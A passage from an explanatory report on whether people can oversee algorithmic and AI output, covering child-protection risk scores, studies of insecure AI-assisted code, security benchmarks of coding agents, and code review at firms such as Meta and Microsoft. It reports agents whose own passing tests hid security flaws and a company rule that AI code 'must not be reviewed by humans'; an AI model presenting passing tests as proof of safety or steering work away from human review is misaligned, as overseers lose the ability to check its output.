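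Sometimes the workers guessed the score before looking at it. If the score matched their decision, they accepted it without criticism. They disregarded middling scores even when they were unsure, and one worker called a 12 "a very neutral number". When the score contradicted them, they usually faulted the tool instead of reconsidering the case. The researchers found only two decisions that a score changed. In both, the team had decided against an investigation and then saw a high score, a 16 in a case of suspected physical abuse and a 20 in one of suspected sexual abuse.

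Their complaints about the tool's reliance on history and lack of context were often sensible, since some families with high scores were already in contact with social workers. But they also had some mistaken beliefs about the tool, such as that a parent's criminal record affected the score. This version did not use criminal records. A reviewer who doesn't know what goes into a score can't tell whether it repeats evidence they already have or adds new information.

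The transcripts show how workers justified their decisions, but not whether the decisions were right, because the study did not follow the children. It found no statistically significant association between decisions and scores. The Colorado hospital trial found a similarly flat relationship between scores and investigations, yet the children's health improved, so a lack of association can't show that a score is useless. The score may also have influenced more than the two decisions that changed, since a team that expects to see a score may prepare differently. Cameras may have affected what workers said, too.

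### Oversight and the design of the setting

These results weaken the claim that people can't oversee a score, because both groups of reviewers did better on at least some measures than they would have by following the score mechanically. The Dane County judge avoided many unnecessary bail demands that following the tool would have led to. The Colorado teams declined to investigate many high-scoring families, and the children in those families later had about average levels of harm.

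The judge's review prevented the tool from doing damage, but the judge was just as accurate without the tool. A tool is worth having only if the reviewer also learns something from it. The two child protection trials provide the best evidence that reviewers do, but neither tested whether workers could recognise a particular score as wrong. Green's proposal that agencies show their oversight works before they adopt a tool fits these mixed results better than a general verdict on human reviewers.

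Differences in design may explain part of the contrast. In the Colorado hospital trial, the supervisor usually read out the score after the team had heard the allegation but before it deliberated, so the score could still influence the discussion. In Douglas County, the team had already decided, so the score could only support or contradict its decision. Both counties used a 1-to-20 score for removal from home, built by the same group of developers. Dane County's judge received a recommendation on whether to demand bail, which leaves less to interpret than a number and may invite the judge to simply agree or disagree.

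Grimon and Mills point to two other features of their setting. The workers knew the allegation, which the risk score didn't use, so they knew where their own judgment could add something. They also made decisions as a group. Grimon and Mills found no clear sign that larger teams achieved greater gains in children's health, and they couldn't compare teams with individuals because the county had no individual decision-makers. None of the trials varied the timing, the format or the number of reviewers while keeping everything else the same, so these explanations remain hypotheses.

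The trials also had different measures of success. The bail study measured whether each decision correctly anticipated a new crime, while the Colorado study measured whether children were hospitalized less often. A score could help a team notice which families would benefit from an investigation, even if it did not help the team predict what would happen to those families without one. The Colorado trial would detect that benefit, but a study of predictive accuracy might miss it.

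Even a helpful score may lose its influence as the novelty wears off. *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) studied a county in the western United States where, because of a technical constraint, teams could see scores in morning meetings but not in afternoon ones. In about 130,000 records from 2020 to 2023, access to the score slightly reduced investigations of low-risk families but not of higher-risk ones. The effects were concentrated in the early months and then weakened. In the Colorado hospital trial, the benefit held steady for the first three-quarters of the children but was absent for the last quarter. Those children had the shortest follow-up, so it is unclear whether the effect faded or had not yet had time to appear.

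## The Stanford study: less secure code, believed to be more secure

Unlike a hotline worker with a risk score, a programmer can run an AI's answer and see whether it works. Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2023), in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, tested how much that helps when the code also has to withstand an attacker. They gave 47 people short programming tasks and let 33 of them use an AI assistant. On four of the five tasks they analysed, a smaller share of people with the assistant than without it wrote secure code. On all five, people with the assistant rated their own answers as more secure, on average, than people without it rated theirs.

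### Five tasks and an early assistant

Two-thirds of the participants were undergraduates, about a fifth were graduate students, and the rest wrote code professionally. They had up to two hours, knew that the problems were related to security, and could search the web. A randomly selected group could also use the assistant, Codex, a 2022 OpenAI model trained on public code. They typed requests in a side window and could copy the output into their answers.

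Two of the researchers read every solution, listed the mistakes and ranked them by severity. They used this list to define what counted as secure, partially secure and insecure for each task. Two raters then graded each solution, and a majority of three researchers settled disagreements. They graded separately whether the code worked.

| Task | Secure with assistant | Secure without | Typical flaw |
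|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt a message (Python) | 21% | 43% | A cipher that is easy to break |
| Sign a message digitally (Python) | 3% | 21% | Poor random numbers |
| Open files from one directory only (Python) | 12% | 29% | Ways out of the directory |
| Add a student to a database (JavaScript) | 36% | 50% | SQL injection |
| Write 7000000 as "7,000,000" (C) | Inconclusive | Inconclusive | Numbers too large for their storage |

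The two groups differed most clearly on the encryption task. About half of the assistant users submitted an answer in the worst category, compared with two of the 14 people without the assistant. Some used substitution ciphers, which replace each letter with another and which a hobbyist can break by hand. In a subtler case, the assistant suggested a strong cipher that also produces a tag for detecting changes to the message. The suggested code never returned the tag, so the participant assumed it was unnecessary and left it out.

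In the database task, the assistant often built the command by pasting the user's text into it. This allows SQL injection, in which someone enters part of a command instead of a name and the database executes it. The usual defence is to send the command and the text separately. In the C task, the assistant kept answering in other programming languages and nobody copied its output directly, so the task provides little evidence about what happens when people accept AI code.

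### A file function that passes its test

The file task shows how a flaw can survive an honest check. Participants had to write a function that opens a file but refuses any file outside the directory "/safedir". One of them asked the assistant for a function that opens files, and then added the restriction to the request. The assistant returned code that checked whether the path started with "/safedir", and the participant accepted it. Such a function looks roughly like this:

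```
def open_file(path):
    if path.startswith("/safedir"):
        return open(path)
    return None
```

Someone testing it would probably try a file inside the directory and a file outside it. The function handles both correctly, as the first two rows show:

| Path | Starts with "/safedir"? | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| /safedir/notes.txt | Yes | Opens the permitted file |
| /etc/passwd | No | Refuses |
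| /safedir/../etc/passwd | Yes | Opens /etc/passwd |
| /safedir/latest, a link to /etc/passwd | Yes | Opens /etc/passwd |

In a path, ".." means "go up one directory", so the third path enters "/safedir", leaves it and ends at a system file that lists the computer's user accounts. In the last row, "latest" is a symbolic link, a directory entry that points to a file elsewhere. The check also lets through a neighbouring directory called "/safedir-old", because its name begins with "/safedir".

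The function compares the text of the paths when it should compare the locations they lead to. A safer version first uses the operating system to find where the path leads, following every ".." and every link, and then checks whether that location is inside "/safedir". Participants who did this either knew the technique already or found it on the web.

By Perry and colleagues' percentages, 15 people with the assistant wrote a working function, meaning one that opened the permitted files, but only two of those functions were also secure. Without the assistant, five people wrote a working function, and three of those were secure. Of all the people in each group, 6 percent with the assistant and 21 percent without it wrote a function that was both working and secure.

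### Why working code is weak evidence of secure code

The claim that the function never opens a forbidden file must hold for every path anyone could type, including those no ordinary user would think of. Suppose one ordinary request in a million contains a path like the one in the third row. A thousand tests drawn from ordinary use would then miss the flaw about 99.9 percent of the time, but an attacker who knows the trick could exploit it with a single request.

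Unsafe code can produce output that looks correct. In the signing task, one participant took the assistant's code, added a missing import, wrote tests and submitted the answer once it passed them. The flaw was in the random numbers the signing method relies on. A signature made with predictable numbers still verifies, but an attacker who can guess the numbers can work out the secret key and forge other signatures.

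A test can detect either flaw if somebody writes it with the attack in mind, but a person who thinks of testing "/safedir/../etc/passwd" would probably have already guarded against it. The assistant often chose code libraries whose documentation explicitly warns that they are insecure. Perry and colleagues suggest that people with the assistant may have been less likely to search the web, where they might have seen such warnings.

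### Confidence and trust

Participants rated how strongly they agreed that they had solved each task securely, with higher numbers meaning stronger agreement. Among those whose encryption answers were insecure, the average was 3.5 with the assistant and 2.0 without it. Assistant users also rated how much they had trusted the AI to produce secure code. On the file task, those with insecure answers averaged 4.0 and those with secure answers averaged 1.5. The other tasks showed the same pattern, with averages of 3.53 and 1.0 for signing.

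Trust may have led people to check less. One participant who couldn't remember a requirement for a cryptographic key said, "I will test this later but I'll trust my AI for now". But people who knew the subject may also have both distrusted the assistant and written better code, in which case lowering someone's trust would not by itself make their code safer. Participants with security experience did copy less of the assistant's output on the encryption task, 9 percent compared with 22 percent for the others.

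Some of these averages come from very few people. Only one assistant user gave a secure signing answer, so the 1.0 is a single person's rating. The ratings also can't measure calibration in the strict sense, because agreeing strongly with a statement isn't the same as giving it a 90 percent chance of being true. They can still show that one group felt safer than another while doing worse.

The researchers also compared each answer with the most similar output the assistant had given that person. 87 percent of the secure answers differed substantially from that output, and the researchers describe these answers as having needed significant edits. This suggests that people rarely got a secure answer by accepting the assistant's output. It doesn't show that they found and fixed flaws in it, since someone who ignored the assistant and worked alone would also produce very different code.

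### How strong the evidence is

The control group had 14 people, so each accounts for about seven percentage points. The researchers ran a regression that adjusted for security classes, student status and years of programming, and counted some partially secure answers as secure. Over all five tasks, the odds of a secure answer with the assistant were about 0.53 times the odds without it. A rough 95 percent range runs from 0.28 to 1.02, which just includes 1, meaning no difference (*p* = 0.056). For encryption alone the *p*-value was 0.018, which missed the threshold of 0.01 set to correct for the higher chance of a false alarm when testing several tasks. No other task had a *p*-value close to that threshold.

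Perry and colleagues also compared particular grades directly and found several differences with *p*-values below 0.05. The encryption result is fairly solid. The signing result compares one secure answer out of 33 with three out of 14. An exact test, which suits such small numbers better than the test they used, gives a *p*-value of about 0.07 instead of 0.039. For SQL injection, the text of the paper reports vulnerable answers from 36 percent of assistant users and 7 percent of the control group, but its results table gives 21 percent for the control group. If the table is right, the difference could easily be due to chance.

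According to the abstract, people with the assistant wrote "significantly less secure code". The data support a weaker claim, that the assistant probably made these participants' code less secure, but 47 people are too few to measure precisely by how much. Most were students, and their grades and jobs did not depend on the outcome. They were also writing code with help, in pieces short enough to read in a minute, which is a different task from approving a finished change that somebody else wrote.

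### Little harm in C

Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues (2022), in *Lost at C*, reached a more reassuring result with an even weaker OpenAI model. They asked 58 students to write eleven functions for a shopping list in C, where programmers manage the computer's memory directly and small mistakes can be dangerous. Half of the students received the model's suggestions as they typed. Everyone had two weeks. Three of the researchers then spent 66 person-hours reading the code together, without knowing who had used the assistant.

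Failing to find a difference in a small study proves little, so the researchers tested whether they could rule out that students with the assistant had over 10 percent more severe weaknesses per line than the others. For functions that compiled, they could (*p* = 0.04). For functions that also passed the basic tests, the assisted group's average rate was 22 percent lower, but the result narrowly missed the usual threshold (*p* = 0.06). The 10 percent margin is a convention borrowed from medical trials, and a bank might choose a stricter one.

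The assisted students wrote about 13 percent more lines, so counting weaknesses per line favours them. In functions that passed the tests, they had 2.24 severe weaknesses per function, against 2.14 for the other students. The difference is small and fits the conclusion that the assistant did little harm.

The tests hardly separated safe functions from unsafe ones. Functions that passed had about as many severe weaknesses on average as all functions that compiled (2.21 and 2.09). In one example, a student accepted a suggestion that writes an item's name into a piece of memory without limiting its length. A short name like "milk" fits, but a long enough name runs past the end of that memory and overwrites whatever comes next. The count also includes many less dramatic faults, especially missing checks for empty references.

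Sandoval and colleagues also traced the source of the weaknesses in the assisted students' code. The students had written 60 percent of the code and introduced 63 percent of the weaknesses themselves. The other weaknesses came from the AI's suggestions, and in more than half of those cases the student had edited the suggestion but left the weakness in place. Editing AI code therefore doesn't prove that anyone has checked it, which is another reason for caution about the 87 percent in the Stanford study.

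The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest, because the Stanford study found no clear harm in its C task either. A much larger comparison also found a different result in C than in other languages. Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026), in *What is the Difference Between Me and You?*, took 787,562 functions written by people and had AI models write a counterpart to each from its description. In Python and Java, automatic scanners reported more security problems, and more severe ones, in the AI versions. In C, the human versions had more of the high-severity problems. No developer chose or edited the AI versions, so the comparison covers only the code people receive from AI, before they do anything with it.

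Both user studies are now history. Their assistants completed short passages of code, whereas current agents write whole applications, run them and test them.

### Has anyone measured confidence again?

Two teams have done so with professional developers and newer models, though neither used the agents of late 2026. Jost, Horstmann and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security*, hired 159 developers, mostly freelancers, to write login and link-saving functions for a website. A third worked without AI, a third with the free version of Google's Gemini and a third with the paid version. The researchers awarded up to five points for avoiding five common weaknesses. Working submissions averaged 1.81 points without AI, 2.07 with the free version and 2.26 with the paid one. These differences could be due to chance, but they are in the opposite direction from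 the Stanford result.

Gemini seemed to help with some weaknesses but not others. About 19 percent of submissions stored passwords insecurely with it, compared to 40 percent without it. Nearly everyone in all three groups failed to stop a malicious website from sending requests in a logged-in user's name.

The developers rated the security of their own solutions at 5.23 out of 7 without AI, 5.41 with the free version and 5.48 with the paid one. These ratings were slightly higher with AI, but so were their actual security scores. The larger gap was between the ratings and the scores, which were about two out of five in all three groups.

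In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026) had 44 professional developers write two pieces of Java code, one with GitHub Copilot running on GPT-4o and one without AI. One task was to open a secure connection to a server. The other was to let an application count a user's unread Gmail messages without learning the password. Copilot raised the number of working solutions to the Gmail task from 10 of 22 to 20 of 22. No solution to either task was fully secure, with or without Copilot.

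Since nobody met the standard, the study provides little evidence on whether Copilot made a secure solution more or less likely. It provides more evidence about confidence. Developers disagreed with the statement that they had solved the task securely after only 11 of 88 attempts. Three of those 11 attempts used Copilot and eight did not, a difference that Mousavi and colleagues did not find statistically significant.

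The newer studies confirm that developers overestimate the security of their code, but not that AI makes the overestimate worse. People working without an assistant were overconfident too. Perry and colleagues may have detected either a real effect of an early model on inexperienced users or a chance difference between small groups. No one appears to have made a comparable measurement of people who direct today's agents. It would matter more now because those people read a smaller share of the code.

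A more consistent finding across the studies is that developers rarely mention security when they ask an assistant for code. In the Stanford study, about 1 percent of requests mentioned security or safety. Only two of Mousavi and colleagues' 44 developers deliberately raised security, although all 44 knew that the researchers would assess it. Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *From Preventive to Reactive*, interviewed 15 professional engineers and watched them code with Gemini. None included a security requirement in the first request, not even those who had just described the relevant danger in the interview. The engineers had shifted from considering security while writing code to considering it during review, when they did so less consistently and under time pressure.

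### What current models write

If the request does not mention security, the security of the code depends on what the model does unprompted. Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, tested six leading agents, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol, on 450 tasks they built from 150 real vulnerabilities. The instructions described only what the software should do. One set of hidden tests checked whether it did so, and another attacked the running program. Depending on the agent, 73.6 to 91.3 percent of the results worked, but only 16.4 to 25.1 percent both worked and withstood the attack.

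The file-path flaw is still common. On tasks about paths and files, the agents produced code that both worked and was secure in 24 percent of attempts. Wu and colleagues describe a program that imports documents from an archive. It handles normal archives correctly, but a specially made one can make it write files outside the intended directory.

In another case, an agent's own tests would have given a reviewer no hint of a security flaw. Kimi-K3, a Chinese model, rebuilt part of a program that imports settings from uploaded files. It wrote 27 tests, found and fixed a fault with damaged archives, and ended with 33 passing tests. Its code passed all 14 hidden functional tests but failed all four security tests, because an uploaded file could make the program create objects of the attacker's choosing.

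Wu and colleagues deliberately chose places where a developer had once made a serious mistake, and favoured vulnerabilities with large fixes in large programs, so these rates don't describe everyday code. *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (2026) reports that Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, running on the Sonnet 5.5 model, produced working code in 94.2 percent of attempts at 48 other tasks, and working and secure code in 86.7 percent. So about 8 percent of its working programs failed on security, compared with about 72 percent of GPT-5.6-Sol's in Wu and colleagues' harder benchmark. The models differ, but the choice of tasks probably explains most of that gap. Improta and colleagues used 600 tasks that had already caused trouble for earlier models or for people, and found that scanners reported security problems in about a third of Claude Opus 4.8's answers.

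A reviewer therefore can't treat any of these percentages as the chance that the next pull request has a security flaw. The kind of flaw is more predictable. In Wu and colleagues' tests, the agents did best on memory safety, where 34 percent of attempts were working and secure. They did worst on tasks where the program had to withhold certain information, at under 1 percent. Careful programmers routinely check the limits of a piece of memory, and they can see from the code where a check belongs. But someone who knows the program's purpose has to specify which customer details a web page may show to strangers, because that rule can't be worked out from the code. Human reviewers may have the most to add there.

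Asking for secure code helps to a limited extent. Wu and colleagues added one sentence to every task, asking for code free of plausible vulnerabilities. The share of results that both worked and were secure rose by 15 to 22 percentage points for three of the four models they retested, to between 38 and 46 percent, and by about one point for the fourth. The models still followed rules about withholding information almost as rarely as before. In the easier set of 48 tasks, a similar request made more programs secure but fewer functional, so the share that were both rose only from 86.7 to 87.9 percent.

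More detailed requirements also change the code there is to review. In *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings*, Andročec (2026) had Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI (a coding agent, not the 2022 model of the same name) build 400 small web applications. Half of the requests included a fixed paragraph of security requirements, such as how to store passwords and handle user input. Scanners reported about a third fewer problems per application with this paragraph, and high-severity problems in the agents' own code fell by nearly half. Nobody confirmed that attackers could exploit any of the reported problems.

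The same paragraph roughly doubled the number of outside packages the applications declared. The agents often added login systems to applications that had no users, and these systems brought in packages with known vulnerabilities. A reviewer of such an application would find fewer faults in the agent's code but would have about twice as many outside packages to check.

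## Code review at companies where AI writes much of the code

The programmers in the Stanford study judged code they had requested themselves. At many software companies, a colleague must also approve the code before it becomes part of the product, and that colleague may know nothing about the request until the pull request arrives.

Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) describe the usual code review procedure in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*. The code's author submits a change, and either the author or a software tool picks one or more reviewers. The reviewers read the changed lines and attach comments, and the author answers and revises. This can take several rounds before the reviewers accept or reject the change. The procedure is a lighter successor to the code inspection, a structured meeting in which people with assigned roles examined the code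 together.

Review is only one of several checks on a code change. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) explains that the code's author also submits a test plan, and that automated tests run on the change. Meta then releases the change in stages, while engineers watch for problems and can quickly undo it.

### What review changed before AI

Reviewers look for mistakes, but most of the changes they prompt make code easier to maintain. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) cites a classification by Beller and colleagues in which only 15 percent of the changes resulting from review affected how the code functioned. The rest improved things such as its structure or documentation. Review also spreads knowledge of the code through a team, so more than one person can repair it.

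The 15 percent figure is weak evidence of how well reviewers find faults. Authors and automated tests may have removed most faults before review, and the count omits faults that nobody notices, because they don't lead to changes. To learn what reviewers miss, a researcher has to know where the faults are and record who finds them.

### Longer looks at code labelled as AI-generated

Khojah and colleagues studied reviewers' attention, and although they planted faults in the code, they did not record who found them. They had 32 practitioners from 20 organisations review four Python files, presented as pull requests, while a device tracked their eyes. Labels attributed some passages to CodeForgeAI, a fictional AI tool, although people had written all the code before ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot came out. Each passage appeared with the label for some reviewers and without it for others, so code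 quality could not explain a difference in how they read labelled and unlabelled passages.

Reviewers looked longer at labelled code. The label made almost no difference for passages of a few simple lines, but it added about 15 seconds (60 percent) for one 25-line passage and about five seconds (a third) for a six-line passage with nested conditions. These times include only the periods when reviewers' eyes rested on the passage.

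The researchers measured thoroughness by how far participants' eyes jumped between resting points. Short jumps suggest line-by-line reading, and long ones suggest skimming. The label did not change the length of the jumps, even though many participants said they had read the labelled code more thoroughly. The measure is indirect, because someone whose eyes rest longer on each line may be thinking harder about it without making shorter jumps.

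Besides naming an author, the label highlighted the passage and displayed the prompt that had supposedly produced it. Fourteen participants used the prompt in their review, and half of them treated it at least partly as a requirement, checking whether the code did what it specified. One engineer's eyes moved back and forth between the prompt and the code. Participants may therefore have spent some of the extra time comparing the code with the prompt, which they could not do for unlabelled passages. Prompts specify little, however, and developers rarely mention security in them.

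This experiment can't show whether the extra seconds helped. The planted faults included wrong variables and wrong function calls, but the researchers told participants that their performance would not be assessed. An earlier eye-tracking study they cite found that people who looked longer at buggy code found more bugs. Looking longer may have helped them find the bugs, but a reviewer who has noticed something odd will also keep looking at it.

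Twelve of the 32 said they applied different criteria to labelled code. Those who trusted AI more expected it to get the logic right, so they looked at style and consistency, while those who trusted it less checked the logic. A reviewer with a mistaken idea of what AI gets wrong could therefore spend the extra time checking the wrong things. One game developer said that strangely complex code from a person probably has a reason, but the same code from an AI looks suspicious. That suspicion may be useful, but it also means the reviewer can no longer assume that the author thought the problem through.

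The set-up also gives an idea of how long careful reading takes. The files averaged 77 lines and reviewers had up to ten minutes for each, so a reviewer who used all ten would read about 460 lines an hour. At that pace, the 2,000-line pull request from the beginning would take more than four hours. The median developer in Newman and colleagues' survey spends six to ten hours a week on review. The ten minutes were a limit, not a measurement of how fast people can read carefully, and a large change connected to other files would probably take longer per line.

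### More code for each reviewer

At Meta, the average change merged by a person contained 105.9 percent more significant lines of code than a year earlier. Changes per developer rose by 51 percent, and Adams and colleagues attribute over 80 percent of that increase to AI agents. If both figures describe the same set of changes, each developer now produces about three times as many lines (2.06 × 1.51 ≈ 3.1). The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell, although the paper does not say by how much. Some large groups had thousands of changes waiting.

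Fiona Fung, a director of engineering for Anthropic's Claude Code, said in June 2026 that writing code, writing tests and restructuring code rarely slow the team down any more. According to O'Reilly's *coding was never a bottleneck*, she named verification, code review and security as the new bottlenecks.

In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, the Harvard economists Chen and Stratton (2026) looked for the same pattern across hundreds of firms. They used records from Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking the work of engineering teams. Jellyfish checked the manuscript for proprietary information but did not review its scientific content. The economists compared firms that adopted AI coding agents at different times, assuming the firms would otherwise have changed in similar ways.

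The November 2026 version of their paper covers 720,542 engineers at 655 firms. Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, reports these estimates from it:

| After a firm adopts AI agents | Change |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | +44% |
| Pull requests | +35.7% |
| Time from submission to approval | +56.1% |
| Comments per change | +38.6% |
| Labour spent on review | +43.4% |
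| Tasks completed | +13.7% (borderline significant) |
| Bug reports per developer | No significant change |

The estimates are not yet stable. The August version of the paper, which used data up to March 2026 and a somewhat different set of firms, found a 30 percent rise in lines of code and no significant rise in completed tasks. In both versions, though, the amount of code grew much more than the number of completed tasks.

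Taken at face value, the figures show that review labour grew almost exactly as much as the number of lines, so labour per line stayed about the same. Pull requests became only about 6 percent longer on average (1.44 ÷ 1.357 ≈ 1.06), which means reviewers left roughly 30 percent more comments per line. These figures do not suggest that reviewers are approving code without reading it. Firms have widely adopted AI review tools, but people still do most of the reviewing and commenting.

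Woodruff had argued two days earlier that most teams respond to the increase in code by approving it without proper review, but withdrew the claim after reading the paper. Woodruff now sees review as a safeguard that works even when there is a lot of code to check. Reviewers receive more code, but customers get only slightly more software and reported bugs do not increase, because reviewers send the bad code back.

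That explanation fits the estimates, but so do others. Agents may write more code than a task needs, and the extra lines would not produce more finished work even if reviewers caught nothing. The count of bug reports is also a weak measure of what reviewers missed, because it omits outages and a security hole can go unreported for years. Firms that pay to analyse their engineering may also be more disciplined than others. Newman and colleagues cite research on a mid-sized company where managers ordered a doubling of output with AI. The review load doubled too, and AI review largely replaced human review.

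### From lines of code to design and intent

Newman and colleagues interviewed 24 people at Microsoft, most of them chosen because they review a lot of code, and then surveyed developers there by email. They received 2,590 usable responses, from about 9 percent of the people they had emailed. Three of the four researchers work at Microsoft, and the fourth was an intern there.

Of the 322 respondents who saw the question, 71 percent agreed that their review had shifted towards higher-level concerns such as design and intent, and 14 percent disagreed. More than half also said they now spend more effort checking that a change addresses the right problem. Some interviewees welcomed the shift because AI tools fix small defects before a person looks at the code. Others had to make it because they could no longer read everything.

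Reviewers who concentrate on intent can miss flaws in the details. A reviewer who checked only the intent of the Stanford study's file function would have approved it, because the flaw was in how a single line worked. Reviewers who concentrate on intent should be better at catching mistakes that depend on a program's purpose, such as showing customers' data to strangers. Whether they catch more flaws overall depends on how reliably something else checks the details.

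Respondents who had worked as developers before AI also compared their reviews with earlier ones. Each item in this table went to between 242 and 317 people:

| Experience in review, compared with before AI | More often | Less often |
|---|---|---|
| The change was too large | 60% | 13% |
| The author could not explain or justify a change | 49% | 26% |
| The review was less thorough than the reviewer wanted | 47% | 19% |
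| The code was subtly incorrect | 40% | 26% |
| The description lacked needed context | 20% | 47% |

Some things did improve. Descriptions more often gave reviewers the context they needed, and respondents reported fewer repeated mistakes. But interviewees said that AI-written descriptions often left out the reason for the change. Both accounts may be right if agents now fill in descriptions that hurried authors would have left empty.

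Such a description cannot replace an author who understands the code. When a reviewer asks why a line is there, a person who wrote it can answer from knowledge that is not in the code, but an author who has not read the agent's work can only pass the question back to the agent. One interviewee described trying to coach the AI through the author's replies, and ending up with more responsibility while the author had none.

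Reviewers also used to read code less closely when they trusted its author. One interviewee said that this no longer works, and that every change now needs the scrutiny given to an intern's code. Reviewers could not tell how much to rely on an author's good reputation without knowing how closely the author had worked with the AI.

In one false approval described in the interviews, an AI-written change fixed the reported problem but broke the way people almost always view their mail. The team noticed only after merging it. The change could look correct to anyone who compared it with the original complaint, and noticing the damage required knowing the rest of the product.

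Pressure makes such approvals more likely. About 41 percent of respondents felt pressure to review faster at least half the time. One interviewee said of colleagues, "they want an approval, they don't want a review". Reviewers seem to know that the pressure affects their work, since more than a third said at least half the time they reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted. The survey can't show whether they know which of their approvals were wrong.

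### AI review has not relieved the pressure

Of the 2,590 respondents, 82 percent had used AI to review code, most often to understand a change. Many also had it draft comments, which they then checked. 78 percent thought AI had improved the quality of their reviews, and 4 percent thought it had made them worse. But 54 percent said AI comments missed important issues at least half the time, and 46 percent worried at least half the time that their own review had been insufficient after they relied on AI.

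People who used AI for review did not find it easier to keep up. Newman and colleagues tried four measures of use and exposure, and none was associated with less difficulty. People who had used it at all reported slightly more difficulty. This is probably because people with overflowing queues turn to AI for help, as some interviewees did. They might have fallen even further behind without it, so the survey doesn't show that AI review is useless. It does suggest that a company can't solve the problem just by installing an AI reviewer.

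The practices that respondents chose most often require more work from the author. Asked to pick the two most helpful practices they had seen, apart from AI review, 27 percent chose expecting authors to review their own changes before submitting them, and 26 percent chose giving reviewers more context on the author's intent. Only 11 percent chose blocking changes above a certain size, though fewer respondents had seen that tried. These figures reflect opinions, and nobody measured whether the practices led reviewers to catch more flaws.

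### A risk score that decides what people read

Meta has gone further and lets some changes skip human review altogether. Its system, RADAR, relies partly on a single risk score, which a statistical model gives each change based on how likely it is to cause harm, chiefly a production incident (a failure in the live product). The score is similar to the hotline's 1-to-20 score, except that Meta uses it to decide whether anyone needs to review the change at all.

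A change written by an AI agent must pass several checks in turn before it is merged automatically. Its type of task must have had no production incidents in the previous 60 days and few changes that engineers later reversed. Fixed rules exclude open-source code and code subject to financial-reporting law. The risk score must place the change among the safest half of all changes if the task is on an approved list, or the safest fifth if it is not. Finally, a language model reads the code and must rate its confidence that the change is safe at 8 out of 10 or more. Changes that pass are merged after a delay, during which a person can still object. By default, only the safest 5 percent of changes that people submit themselves can be merged before a person has reviewed them.

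By the time of the paper, RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them. Engineers reverted RADAR-reviewed changes a third as often as other changes, and production incidents were a fiftieth as frequent.

These comparisons do not show that RADAR reviews code better than people do, because the system selects changes that were already unlikely to cause trouble. In an example Adams and colleagues give of how the score should perform, flagging the riskiest 10 percent of changes catches 60 percent of those that cause incidents. A flagged change would then be 13.5 times as likely to cause an incident as an unflagged one, regardless of who reviewed it. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that changes were not assigned at random. They also report that RADAR cut the median time to complete a change by "over 330%", which is impossible as stated because a time cannot fall by more than 100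 percent.

The paper reports in a footnote that specialists examined the incidents individually and deemed none "to have been detected by a human reviewer". The wording is unclear, but it apparently means that human review would not have prevented any of them. If so, this is the paper's most relevant evidence on what was lost, although it rests on the hindsight of the company's own staff.

### Should a person read every change?

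Software companies and standards bodies disagree about whether humans should review AI-written code. Newman and colleagues quote an instruction that the company StrongDM gives its coding agents: "Code must not be reviewed by humans." They also cite guidelines from OWASP, a software security organisation, and Debian, a volunteer project that produces an operating system. Both sets of guidelines require a human to review every pull request.

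Requiring reviewers to read every change can let through more flaws than having them read a few carefully, unless the company also gives them enough time. Suppose, for illustration, that all changes are equally long, that the riskiest tenth contains 60 percent of the changes that would cause an incident, as in Meta's example, and that a reviewer with enough time catches 70 percent of the incident-causing changes they read. A team that carefully reads only the riskiest tenth catches 0.6 × 0.7, or 42 percent, of all incident-causing changes. If the team spreads the same hours over every change, each gets a tenth of the time, and the hurried reading would have to catch more than 42 percent to do better.

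Some changes also come in thousands of nearly identical copies, for example when a fixed program renames a function throughout a codebase. Meta has people approve the program, then accepts its changes without having a person review each one. Reading every copy would probably add little.

Managers will also push for faster review because considerable money is at stake. Woodruff reports that Chen and Stratton's model projects a 57.8 percent rise in software output by 2031 if review continues at its present pace, and a 341.4 percent rise if review speeds up as fast as coding does. These figures come from simulations, and the second presumably assumes that review stays as good when it gets faster.

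Defenders of human review can answer that a model trained on past incidents and reversals can't learn from flaws that have caused neither, and many security holes cause neither until someone attacks. Skipping human review of low-scoring changes also makes the omission error routine, because nobody checks the changes that the system didn't flag. The Allegheny workers had other evidence to weigh against a score that was too low, but a reviewer who never receives a change can't correct its score.

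Another argument for human review is that it maintains the knowledge later reviews require. According to Woodruff's account of the Harvard data, people who already knew the code did 82.8 percent of reviews, and they gain some of that knowledge by reviewing. If a company stops reading routine changes, it may find some years later that few people can judge the difficult ones. One of the Microsoft interviewees called review the main way of understanding what is happening in the product, and so hesitated to let a review agent run unattended. *Code review as human alignment, in the era of LLMs* (ezyang, 2025), which draws on experience with AI-assisted changes to PyTorch, a widely used software library, likewise treats review as a way of keeping people in agreement. Most survey respondents said that review had become less of an opportunity for mentoring, but they were divided on whether it had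 become less valuable for understanding the codebase.

Accountability alone is a weaker argument for requiring a named person to approve each change. Someone who approves hundreds of changes without time to read them can take the blame for a failure but can't do much to prevent one. Green makes this objection to human oversight in government. The rule makes more sense if it also limits how much code anyone may submit, so that reviewers can read each change before approving it.

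How much review code needs also depends on how much harm a failure would do. Osmani (2026) points out in *Agentic Code Review* that a person coding alone for no users faces a different problem from a team maintaining a ten-year-old application. At Meta, each organisation can set its own risk threshold. A private experiment may not need anyone to read its code, but if reviewers' attention is scarce for the part of a bank's software that moves money, that is a reason to hire more reviewers or accept fewer changes.

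For the large middle ground, a company could estimate what it gives up by leaving code unread. It could take changes that an automated system is ready to merge, send a random few percent to experienced reviewers without telling them the system's verdict, and count the serious flaws they find. To learn how often the reviewers miss something, it could plant known flaws among those changes and remove them before release. The dashboards that many managers watch can't measure this loss, because, as Woodruff notes, time to approval falls whether review has become more efficient or reviewers have stopped really checking the code.

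## Artifacts nobody reads in full: program rewrites and computer-checked proofs

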